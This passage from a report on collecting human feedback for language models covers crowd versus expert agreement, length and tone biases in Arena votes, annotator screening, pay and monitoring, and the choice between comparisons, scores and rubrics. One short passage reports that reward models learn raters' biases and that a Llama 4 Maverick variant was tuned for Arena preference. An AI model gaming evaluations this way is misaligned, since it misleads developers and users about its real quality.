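| Does it explore the person's experiences? | 0.74–0.84 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Does it offer practical advice? | 0.69–0.81 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Would it make the person feel validated? | 0.59–0.69 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Does it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.35–0.51 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

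The crowd did well on warmth and relevance, which are easy to see. It did badly on validation and dismissal, where a sentence can sound kind but be dismissive. The experts marked "Yea, we all wish things were different" as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowd annotators agreed, while the others thought it validated emotions, encouraged the person to say more or showed understanding. The model did hardly better than the crowd on dismissal, so it would be a mistake to give it all the annotation work because of its median. The last two columns also slightly overstate how well the crowd and the model did, since they use the median of three experts, which is less noisy than the single experts in the second column.

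Kumar and colleagues conclude that pooling doesn't close the gap. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest because the crowds were tiny. One dataset had a single annotator per reply, another had two, and the newest had a median of three. Averaging three annotators still leaves a third of the individual noise. The four different readings of one sentence look more like noise than shared error, and a larger crowd might have averaged out some of that noise.

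However, the crowd workers also shared some errors, giving higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one dataset, the crowd found strong signs of understanding in half the conversations, while the experts found them in a fifth. Some of this difference may come from the crowd raising every score by the same amount, which would lower the kappa figures but wouldn't change a ranking.

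One result from the same study favours the crowd. In one dataset, the people who had shared their troubles also rated how the replies made them feel. On the six questions with these ratings, crowd scores agreed with them at a median of 0.33 and expert scores at only 0.11. The researchers suspect that the crowd and the people who shared their troubles were both being polite, which would produce agreement without insight. But the result is a reason to prefer the crowd if a developer wants replies that make users feel heard rather than replies that meet a communication professor's standard.

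Training a crowd might narrow the gap, but short training hasn't done so reliably. The annotators behind the "explore" row had up to an hour of training with feedback, and still agreed with the experts at only 0.51. Even a semester of training may not be enough. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 linguistics students label sentences from TED talks according to whether they expressed a feeling, judged a person or appraised a thing. The students had classes, homework and practice in pairs, but didn't reach high agreement. The test was hard, because they were working in a foreign language and with a scheme that linguists find difficult to apply. Still, the result suggests that a project should measure what training achieves before relying on it.

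### Length, formatting and a confident tone

The best-measured shared errors concern style. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd annotators marked errors in the answers, and the authors carefully checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error. The crowd missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the tone was assertive. It reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, although the authors found fewer in the cautious answers, which were shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

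The researchers knew their hypothesis when they did the checking, and the models are now very old. Still, because they changed the tone on purpose, this is better evidence of cause than most of what followed. An earlier part of the study also shows how annotators can agree on a wrong answer. The researchers swapped in responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the response and let it affect their other ratings.

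Much larger datasets come from Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. To separate style from substance, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(strength gap + style weight × style gap)))

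For length, the style gap is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A difference of 20 tokens (word fragments) is therefore large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but very small between answers of 500 and 520. Fitting the formula to the votes gives each model's strength and each style feature's weight. In this 2024 analysis, length mattered far more than any other style feature. Once the researchers controlled for style, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

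Chen, Chiang and colleagues repeated the analysis in April 2025 in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adding emojis and tone. Length had a weight of 0.238, over five times that of any other feature. Headings, lists and bold text helped slightly, and emojis made almost no difference. In head-to-head votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. A few months later, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* described the style weights as fairly stable over time.

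General education doesn't seem to stop people from favoring longer answers. The data company Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers a similar voting system, where 89% of users had a college degree and more than half had a graduate or professional one. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Users even tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. They were mostly asking everyday questions, though, so the figures are weak evidence of how a doctor would judge medical answers.

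In all these voting data, longer answers may win because they are better, for instance because they show their reasoning. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The length weight mixes a bias with a reasonable preference, so subtracting all of it would penalise thoroughness. A cleaner test would be to pad answers without adding content and see whether people still choose them.

Even a modest bias is dangerous in training because a model can learn to exploit it. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of formatting preferences, reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data are enough to give a reward model a significant bias. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the Arena. The blogger Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".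 The model was among those that dropped in Chen and colleagues' ranking once they controlled for style and tone.

Asking a crowd to rate accuracy and style separately may not improve its judgments. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), raters favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating each dimension separately significantly improved the judgments of language models, especially on facts, but did not significantly improve the crowd's. A separate accuracy rating doesn't help people who can't tell that a claim is false. Another option is to add a second source of evidence. Since July 2026, Arena has offered a ranking that combines users' votes with labels on the accuracy of individual claims, with a default weight of 25% for factuality.

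### Splitting the work by criterion

If crowds can judge warmth and relevance but not validation, a project can give crowds and experts the criteria each group judges well. A team at the bank Sber did this for POLLUX, a benchmark of Russian-language models. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts wrote 2,100 prompts from scratch, seven models produced 11,500 answers, and people scored each answer on about 16 of 66 criteria.

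The designers sorted the criteria into groups and matched each group to a panel:

| Criteria | Who scored them | Scores per item |
|---|---|---|
| Serious violations | Crowd and an expert panel | 5 |
| General text quality | Crowd and professional editors | 3 |
| Subjective impressions, such as usefulness and natural language | Crowd and an expert panel | 3 |
| Specific to a field or style | Expert panel for that style | 2 |
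| Specific to a task, such as the metre of a poem | Expert panel for that task | 2 |

Only experts judged whether a poem scanned or a scientific text was credible, which seems right. The hardest criteria got the fewest scores because the project couldn't find enough experts, which is a concern. Two experts disagreed on 15,300 items, just under a tenth of the final set, and there was nobody to break the tie. On criteria that the crowd and the experts both scored, the benchmark averaged the scores equally, so an editor's counted no more than anyone else's. Someone copying the design could give experts more weight on those criteria, or leave out the crowd wherever a pilot shows a large shared error.

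Splitting the work this way also doesn't make it cheap. The scoring took 24,447 hours at an average of $10.73 an hour, which came to about $262,000, or roughly 56 cents a score. Most professionals in richer countries would charge far more. At $25 a score, the 467,751 scores would have cost nearly $12 million. POLLUX is an evaluation set, though, and a training set may not need every answer scored on every criterion.

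### Sending people only the hard items

The other way to save expert time is to let a model label everything and have people check only the labels that look doubtful. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft researchers, tested this on two public sets of preference pairs, one with 161,000 conversations with an assistant and the other with 93,000 pairs of summaries.

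GPT-4o first labels all the pairs, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support GPT-4o's choice. They keep the label where the support is strong and flip it, without human review, where the reward model scores the other answer much higher. Human annotators label pairs from the doubtful range in between, starting with those closest to the flipped ones. The researchers train the next reward model on the confident labels and the human ones, counting each human label four times so that the others don't outweigh it. The cycle then repeats.

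On the conversations, the reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with human labels for 6% of the data. On the summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Giving people the same number of randomly chosen pairs helped far less. Targeting also helped far less without the extra weight on human labels and the removal of doubtful labels. After five rounds in a smaller test on the conversations, accuracy without these steps was 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method. Choosing the right items is therefore not enough, because a few good labels can have little effect when there are many bad ones.

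These figures almost certainly overstate how well the method would work when the target is expert judgment. The project used no annotators of its own, and its "human" labels came from existing datasets. Before the experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on those labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, 25% of them for the conversations and 20% for the summaries. They did this because the datasets contain many mistakes, and models trained on the altered labels did win more often according to a model grader. But the reversals removed the human judgments that are hardest for a reward model to predict. Most of those may be mistakes in a crowd dataset, but in an expert dataset some would be cases where a lawyer noticed something that everyone else missed.

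The method can also miss errors that GPT-4o makes consistently. If GPT-4o consistently prefers longer answers, the reward model learns to prefer them too, and no person sees the resulting mistakes because they look like confident, correct labels. Model graders do have consistent biases of this kind. In September 2026, Arena reported that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Using disagreement within a crowd to decide which items go to experts would fail for the same reason, because annotators who share a bias make the same mistakes and so don't disagree.

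Xu and colleagues guard against this by having users check a sample of the model's confident labels at the start, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 of the conversations. That is enough to discover that the model has misunderstood the task, but a fault that affects one confident label in a hundred would turn up only once or twice and would be easy to dismiss as a slip. A project with expensive experts would do better to reserve part of their time for checking randomly chosen items that the model is confident about. At $25 a judgment, checking 1,000 of them would cost $25,000 and turn up about ten cases of such a fault, enough for someone to see what they have in common.

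## Recruiting, screening and paying annotators

After deciding whose judgment it wants, a project team has to find those people, check that they can judge, and keep them careful over months of repetitive work. Teams usually recruit crowd annotators through platforms such as Prolific. They find experts through data companies, professional contacts or a direct approach. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer Horgan (2026) describes an unexpected email about a network of "generalist" experts that belongs to Mercor, a company that sells expert work to AI developers. These experts write prompts and grade model output.

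The next steps are much the same for crowd annotators and experts. Candidates do a paid trial task, then practise on items with known answers to learn how the project applies its standard. The project hides more of these items in the ordinary work to check whether people keep to the standard, and removes those who don't. Getting the known answers is the hard part. Experts can supply them for crowd annotators, but there may be nobody more qualified to supply them for the experts.

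### How OpenAI chose the InstructGPT annotators

OpenAI's early work shows that written instructions are not enough. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers gave Scale AI instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but they agreed with the company's annotators only 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% on summaries. Annotators chose among four options, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. Correcting for chance gives kappas of only about 0.17 and 0.28. The researchers also warned against using the same people to train and evaluate a model, since good ratings would then show only that the model had learned to please them.

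Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, dealt with both problems when they built InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelancing site, and chose them on four criteria:

- how often they agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive, for instance toxic, sexual or political;
- how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings of several responses to one prompt;
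- how well they answered delicate prompts themselves, on a scale from 1 to 7;
- which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked this instead.

The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 on the third, but the team made the final choice subjectively. Only the ranking test measured judgment of overall quality, and it used the researchers' own rankings as the answer key. After hiring, the team trained the contractors, answered their questions in a shared chat room and rewrote instructions that proved confusing.

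The screened contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same vendors but with no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening did not raise agreement, but it may still have served its purpose. It mostly selected for noticing harmful content, and people who notice different harms may well disagree more.

The second group, which produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the left-out group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The models had evidently learned preferences that this kind of worker shares. Since all the annotators came from the same two vendors, the result doesn't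 show whether a doctor or lawyer would share those preferences.

The same people can also produce different data under different instructions. The contractors prioritised helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

### What a short screening test can catch

*HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, used a simpler procedure that a small team could copy. The researchers gave 50 Prolific workers ten pairs of responses, with one response in each pair clearly better. Workers needed at least nine right answers to qualify, and the project hired 16 people at $16 an hour. All had a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99% on earlier work.

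Someone who guesses has a 1% chance of passing such a test, while someone who gets easy pairs right 90% of the time has a 74% chance. The test therefore removes guessers but also turns away about a quarter of fairly careful people. It doesn't measure how well people judge hard pairs. The annotators' average agreement on the real work ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as standard measures for further screening. Screening annotators by their agreement with each other can make a shared bias worse, just as reliability weights can. For a crowd that will judge legal answers, the screening test should include lawyer-labelled pairs in which the longer, more confident answer is worse.

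A project should also wait for enough hidden test results before removing an annotator. An annotator who is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of scoring below 70% on ten items, and a 4% chance on 40. A project that removes people after ten items will lose many good ones. When it removes someone, it should also recheck the labels they have submitted.

### Why credentials are weak evidence of judgment

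Neither a law degree nor a long career shows that a lawyer can tell which of two machine-written briefs is better. They show only that the lawyer learned the law and that clients or employers kept paying for the work. Mercor screens recruits through AI-run video interviews, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026), but interviews favour people who talk well about their work, which is a poor guide to tacit judgment.

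Psychologists have a fairly settled view of when experience produces reliable intuition. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, expected to disagree with Gary Klein, who studied people such as fire commanders, whose intuition often works. But in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain cues reliably linked to what the person is trying to judge, and the person must have practised at length with quick, clear feedback.

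Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues, some new to the medical literature. Long-term political forecasters don't meet the first condition. In one large study, experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, probably because the events are too complex to predict.

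Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked by feeling their tongues. His predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them.

People with poor intuitions can be as confident as people with good ones, so a candidate's confidence is little help in screening. Skill can also vary between tasks within one job. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is normal, which is a problem for anyone hiring annotators by job title. A litigator who drafts excellent briefs may have had little practice at comparing two briefs written by other people.

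By these standards, a copy editor whose senior colleague corrects every page has had good practice. A reviewer of research proposals may wait years to learn whether an accepted project worked, and will almost never learn whether a rejected one would have. In fields such as fiction, most of the feedback comes from other practitioners, so people can learn passing fashions from it as easily as lasting standards.

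A project can test candidates' judgment directly in several ways. It can show them some pairs of responses again weeks later, in the opposite order, and see whether they make the same choices. It can ask a senior practitioner to damage a good piece of work in a way that a novice would miss, such as removing a key exception from a contract, and see whether candidates prefer the original. It can also ask people in the field to name peers whose judgment they trust, and compare candidates' choices with those peers' choices. Kahneman and Klein describe such peer judgments as the most common way to identify experts in studies of professionals at work.

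These tests need a reasonable number of items. If a candidate scores 75% on 20 pairs, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the test can reject only the worst candidates. With 100 pairs, the margin falls to about 8 points. At ten minutes a pair and $100 an hour, a 100-pair test costs about $1,700 per person, which is worth paying for someone who will label thousands of items.

### One trusted expert or a small panel

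*How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025) advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, as a "benevolent dictator". This avoids conflicting labels and long arguments. The article also suggests that a team that needs five experts to judge one interaction may have given its product too broad a purpose.

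Even a single expert isn't perfectly consistent. In a study that Kahneman and Klein recount, 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A researcher fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments, then compared the model with that clinician on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate, because they applied the same weights every time. A reward model fitted to many judgments by one expert should benefit similarly, since the expert's inconsistencies partly cancel out.

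Collecting more labels from the same expert does not average out that expert's personal taste. The individual noise in the earlier cost calculation includes both day-to-day variation and stable differences between experts. Call the variance of the stable differences T. A model trained on thousands of labels from one expert learns that expert's taste in full, so the expected squared error from taste is T. If k experts with independent tastes divide the same labels equally, a model that learns their average has an expected squared error from taste of T/k. Using three experts instead of one therefore removes two-thirds of this error, and the project pays to recruit and train two more people but not for extra labels.

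A single expert therefore makes sense when the goal is to capture that person's own standard, as with an editor who decides what a magazine publishes. For a standard that belongs to a whole profession, three to five people from different backgrounds are safer. One of them can lead and write the guidelines, but they should all label some of the same items, because otherwise nobody can distinguish the leader's taste from the profession's standard.

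### The market for experts in 2026

Demand has moved towards specialists, sometimes abruptly. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the generalist tutors who trained its chatbot Grok, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). That was about a third of its annotation team. In an announcement quoted in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025), the company said it would immediately expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, hiring in fields such as medicine and finance. It had reportedly paused that hiring by June 2026. Generalists can still find work elsewhere, as Horgan's invitation shows.

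Advertised pay is high, but typical earnings look much lower. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports rates of $100 an hour or more for specialised professionals, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour. However, Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is an average of about $930 a week each, which someone paid $100 an hour would earn in about nine hours. Most contractors must be earning less than the advertised rates, working few hours, or both.

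The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in this business for *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Nearly all said that as projects went on, the demands grew while time limits and pay shrank. One woman joined a Mercor project to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. It stopped two days later, and a manager soon announced its cancellation. On a later, almost identical project, she also had to find prompts the model failed on, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. In November 2025 Mercor also closed a larger project for Meta, which had employed over 5,000 people at its peak, and workers said the company then offered them similar work for less pay (Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*).

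Cancellations waste the weeks that experts have spent learning to apply a standard consistently. The group is hard to reassemble, and replacements may apply the standard differently halfway through the dataset. Falling pay probably also drives away the people with the best other job options, who may be the ones whose judgment the project most needed.

Monitoring can do more direct damage. Some Mercor contractors had to run Insightful, a program that records activity on their computers. It could mark time as unproductive, which might reduce their pay, and if they hadn't typed for a few minutes, a prompt appeared asking whether they were working. Someone deciding which of two long memos is better may not type for 20 minutes, so the program can penalise careful reading. The companies say they need such software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating, which are reasonable aims.

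Time-tracking software can also produce false records. A television writer who feared removal turned the tracker, Insightful, off while he read instructions, and worked unpaid when he exceeded the time limit. If managers base the next limit on records like his, it will be too low for anyone who records all their working time.

Many of these professionals also believe they are training their replacements. An Emmy-winning documentary maker told a colleague that the work was like being handed a shovel to dig their own grave. In 2025, Google's contractor GlobalLogic appeared to be using its human raters, some with doctorates, to train a system that would rate responses automatically, according to internal documents described in Slashdot's summary of a WIRED report.

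At least one contractor has acted on this kind of resentment. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to someone who had worked for several AI companies and sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor doubted that this mattered much because hundreds of others were also rating. It would matter a lot in an expert project with one or two judges per item. Random choices only add noise, but a skilled person who deliberately picks the worse response cancels out an honest colleague of equal skill. Hidden test items would soon expose someone who always did this, but not someone who did it occasionally.

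All of this evidence comes from workers who chose to talk to journalists, and none of the reports measured the quality of the workers' labels. The harms are plausible, but their size is unknown.

### Annotators who submit AI-written work

If an annotator submits a chatbot's answer, the project pays human rates for a model's judgment. The data then contains that model's biases, including any preference for its own style.

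The newest measurement, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (October 2026), is fairly reassuring about Prolific, a good platform. It surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and compared the submission records of 408 others, all weekly ChatGPT users, with chat histories they had donated earlier. AI assistance was rare, but the people who commissioned the work routinely approved it when it did occur. Earlier estimates ranged from 0% to 35% and relied on workers' own reports or on error-prone detectors. The new method also has gaps, since people willing to donate their chats may be more honest than most, and ChatGPT histories don't show use of other chatbots.

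The choice of platform makes a large difference. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (July 2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. Its checks flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. The samples are small, and the true Prolific rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%, but chance can't explain a gap that wide. Everyone in both groups had an approval rate above 98%, so a high approval rate offers little protection.

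The evidence on experts' use of AI is only anecdotal. Cox reports that companies working for OpenAI have fired several contractors for using AI, and one contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Mercor says it removes anyone it confirms has used AI. One retail expert whom Dzieza interviewed had her time limit per task cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots how to write prompts that would defeat them, then asked another chatbot whether the result sounded machine-written. Giving her more time might have prevented this and cost less than catching her.

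Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repeated words, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. Under the rules in an internal document, they must judge the overall pattern and can't use detection software because it is "not reliable". Pangram did well on the prompted excerpts in the fiction study, so that description is too sweeping, but Pangram also missed nearly all the fine-tuned excerpts. A detector that works on a chatbot's usual style may therefore miss disguised text.

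Even a good detector can produce many false accusations when cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 45 AI-written submissions and about 48 honest ones. People who judge submissions themselves can also accuse honest workers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers, 44 of 100 who had collected free-text answers said they had seen AI-written ones. Most of the 44 relied on an AI-like writing style, and only nine had heard it from the workers themselves, but 17 had rejected submissions. Anyone collecting data should look more closely at flagged work before refusing to pay for it.

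Language model use is harder to detect in preference pairs than in written answers, because a click has no writing style. A project can check how long each expert takes, and whether their choices match a particular model grader's much more closely than other experts' choices do. It can also call experts to discuss a few of their recent judgments. The caller should check whether they remember the work and noticed its details, rather than how well they explain their choices, since even an excellent judge may explain a choice badly.

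## Choosing what to ask for

Once a project has its annotators, it has to choose an elicitation format, the form in which it asks for their judgments. Suppose a lawyer is reviewing a model's draft email to a client. The project could ask the lawyer for any of six common things.

| Format | What the lawyer does | Main cost | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two drafts | Reading two drafts | Which draft is better, but not why |
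| Score | Gives the draft 3 out of 5 | Keeping to one scale over many drafts | Roughly how good the draft is |
| Rubric | Checks the draft against a list of criteria | Checking every item, after someone has written the list | Which listed requirements the draft meets |
| Comment | Writes "the deadline is hard to find" | Putting the fault into words | What is wrong, but not exactly where |
| Marked-up comment | Highlights the deadline and writes "move this up" | Finding and marking each fault | What is wrong and where |
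| Edit | Rewrites the email | Producing good work | What a better draft looks like, but not why |

Comparisons and scores can go almost straight into training, but comments usually can't be used until the draft has been rewritten, in practice by a language model, to fix the faults they describe. The project then pairs the original with the improved version, so the quality of the data depends on the rewriter as well as the annotator.

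### Comparisons and scores

People generally find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. Comparisons also avoid the problem of two lawyers who share an opinion of a piece of work but score it differently, one giving it a 3 and the other a 4. A comparison gives only a yes or a no, though, and a project that has scores can always turn them into comparisons by checking which is higher. Even so, scores can be the worse choice.

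In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found evidence that people don't compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. They ran seven tasks with 100 Mechanical Turk workers each. Some workers entered numbers, such as the distance between two cities, while others saw the same items in pairs and chose the larger. When the researchers converted the numbers into choices, 46% of the choices about distance were wrong, compared with 17% when workers chose directly. Comparing was also faster in all seven tasks, partly because a pair needs one answer instead of two.

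Comparing had a much smaller advantage over scoring on the task closest to tacit judgment. For advertising taglines, which have no correct ranking, workers disagreed with each other 29% of the time when comparing and 31% when scoring.

A less noisy answer can still be less informative. Shah and colleagues proved that the error from comparisons shrinks at the same rate as the error from averaged scores as more answers are collected, but with an extra factor that depends on how far apart the items are. Their bounds on that factor are too wide to give a cutoff for choosing between the two formats, so they advise trying both on a few items with known answers.

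Comparing chatbot responses may not reduce noise at all relative to scoring them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of responses, comparing them at one time and scoring them at another. Any two students judging the same pair gave the same verdict (A, B or neither) 59% of the time when comparing, and 54% of the time when the researchers derived the verdict from their scores. After correcting for chance, the difference nearly disappeared, with kappas of 0.40 and 0.38.

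A student's direct choice also matched the choice implied by their own scores only 60% of the time. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format didn't in the other, so a project can't assume that a disputed item is inherently ambiguous. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which probably made these inconsistencies worse.

Scores and comparisons capture somewhat different things, so there is a case for collecting both. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators score two responses from 1 to 5 and then say which was better and by how much. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators still consistently preferred one response. The differences between the resulting reward models were small on RewardBench, a standard test. The best model trained on scores got 93.0%, the best trained only on comparisons got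 92.7%, and training on scores and then comparisons gave 93.7%.

Recording the strength of each preference mattered about as much. The researchers multiplied the training penalty for each pair by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the annotators called the winner slightly better, better or much better. Without this weighting, the model trained only on comparisons fell to 91.5%. Annotators can answer "how much better?" in a second or two, so the question is probably worth asking whenever a project collects comparisons.

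The annotators had also written reasons for their choices, but training on them didn't help. A model trained to write such reasons before choosing scored 88.1%, while one trained only to choose scored 90.0%.

### Comments, marks and edits

Reasons seem more useful when a model acts on them than when it imitates them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) showed four annotators pairs of long responses to difficult questions about a document. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons such as "too wordy" or "misrepresents the source", and then chose the better response. Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that had written the responses, rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. The researchers treated each new version as better than the one before and trained the same model on the resulting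 pairs.

Annotators took 455 seconds per pair to compare two responses and mark passages, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for comparing alone, because they had to read both responses either way. The model trained on the rewrites had an Elo rating of 1634 and the model trained on the comparisons had 1465, so human judges would prefer the first model's response about 73% of the time. With only 263 judgments in the evaluation, the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 81%. A version of the first model trained on the same number of pairs as the other methods scored 1620, so the advantage didn't come from having more pairs.

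The annotators agreed moderately on which response was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly at all on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that the annotators weren't asked to find every fault, so two who marked different passages might accept each other's marks. Similarly, the three writers who objected to the same phrase but fixed it differently might have accepted each other's fixes. A project shouldn't take a vote on marks, as it might on comparisons, because a fault that only one good annotator noticed may still be real.

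A more serious gap in the evidence is that the researchers never had the model rewrite its responses without human feedback. A model told only to improve its draft might have produced some of the same gains, so the experiment doesn't show how much the annotators contributed.

When an expert edits a response directly, no separate rewriter is needed. The edit can also give the model an example of writing it would rarely produce itself, whereas annotators comparing responses can only choose among those the model already produces. The data for *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* includes quality scores for each passage before and after editing, so a single edit supplies a preference pair and two scores.

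Editing works less well when the editor carries out someone else's judgment. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), Wang, Zeng and colleagues had one pool of annotators comment on responses and another edit the responses to fit the comments. Early on, many editors ignored the comments and made the changes they thought were needed. Those edits shortened the responses by 122 characters on average, while edits that followed the comments lengthened them by 33. The researchers suspect that editors found it easier to delete than to write. Editing also seems best suited to responses of middling quality. The researchers excluded responses that most commenters had called perfect, which left nothing to fix, or not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite.

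Comments can also serve as raw material for a rubric. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) reports that rubrics learned from experts' inline comments helped models predict further comments, which suggests that comments contain criteria that apply beyond the draft they were written on.

### Lawyers who compared and lawyers who scored

*JudgmentBench* is the most direct test of comparisons versus rubrics in expert work. Yang and colleagues needed some legal documents to be better than others, without using either format to decide which, so they specified the level in the prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 30 legal tasks at an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" level on six qualities, including depth of analysis, precision and handling of ambiguity. It wrote 50 versions at each level for each task, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

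The researchers deliberately kept the differences in quality modest. GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one 69% of the time, and the good one over the intermediate one 67% of the time. Other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes, had raised this rate to as much as 90%, but the researchers worried that this would make the comparisons too easy.

The 51 lawyers alternated between two formats from task to task. On one task, a lawyer scored three answers, one at each level, against a rubric. On the next, the lawyer compared three answers two at a time. The rubrics came with the tasks from Harvey, a legal AI company whose experts had written and reviewed them. In total, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

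| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favoured the better level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation after pooling the lawyers on each task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the pooled judgments put the three levels in the intended order. Swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, reversing the order gives −1, and random orders average zero.

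The correlations make the gap look much bigger than it is for any one lawyer. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each is right 54.2% of the time. Pooling therefore widens the gap from 13 percentage points to 29. A project that collects one label per pair should plan around the single-judgment figures, because only a project that ranks a few items with many judges will get the benefit shown in the correlations.

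### What the rubrics missed

The rubrics did badly mainly because they seldom separated the answers. When lawyers scored answers from two different levels on the same criterion, they awarded the same points about three-quarters of the time. In the remaining cases, the better answer scored higher only slightly more often than it scored lower (13.3% against 11.1% for excellent and good answers). Some rubrics were also very short, such as the one for choosing the right filing form for a contested proxy statement, which had two criteria.

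This looks more like a weakness of these rubrics than of rubrics in general. Harvey assembled the tasks in 2024, when models missed more of the basics, and a criterion on which most answers now score the same doesn't help rank them. In the five rubrics that Yang and colleagues checked, 80% of the items related to the six qualities in the prompt, but most of those items concerned completeness, so a lawyer had few ways to reward better judgment or more careful handling of ambiguity. Hiring more lawyers to apply the same rubrics would have reduced the noise without adding the missing criteria.

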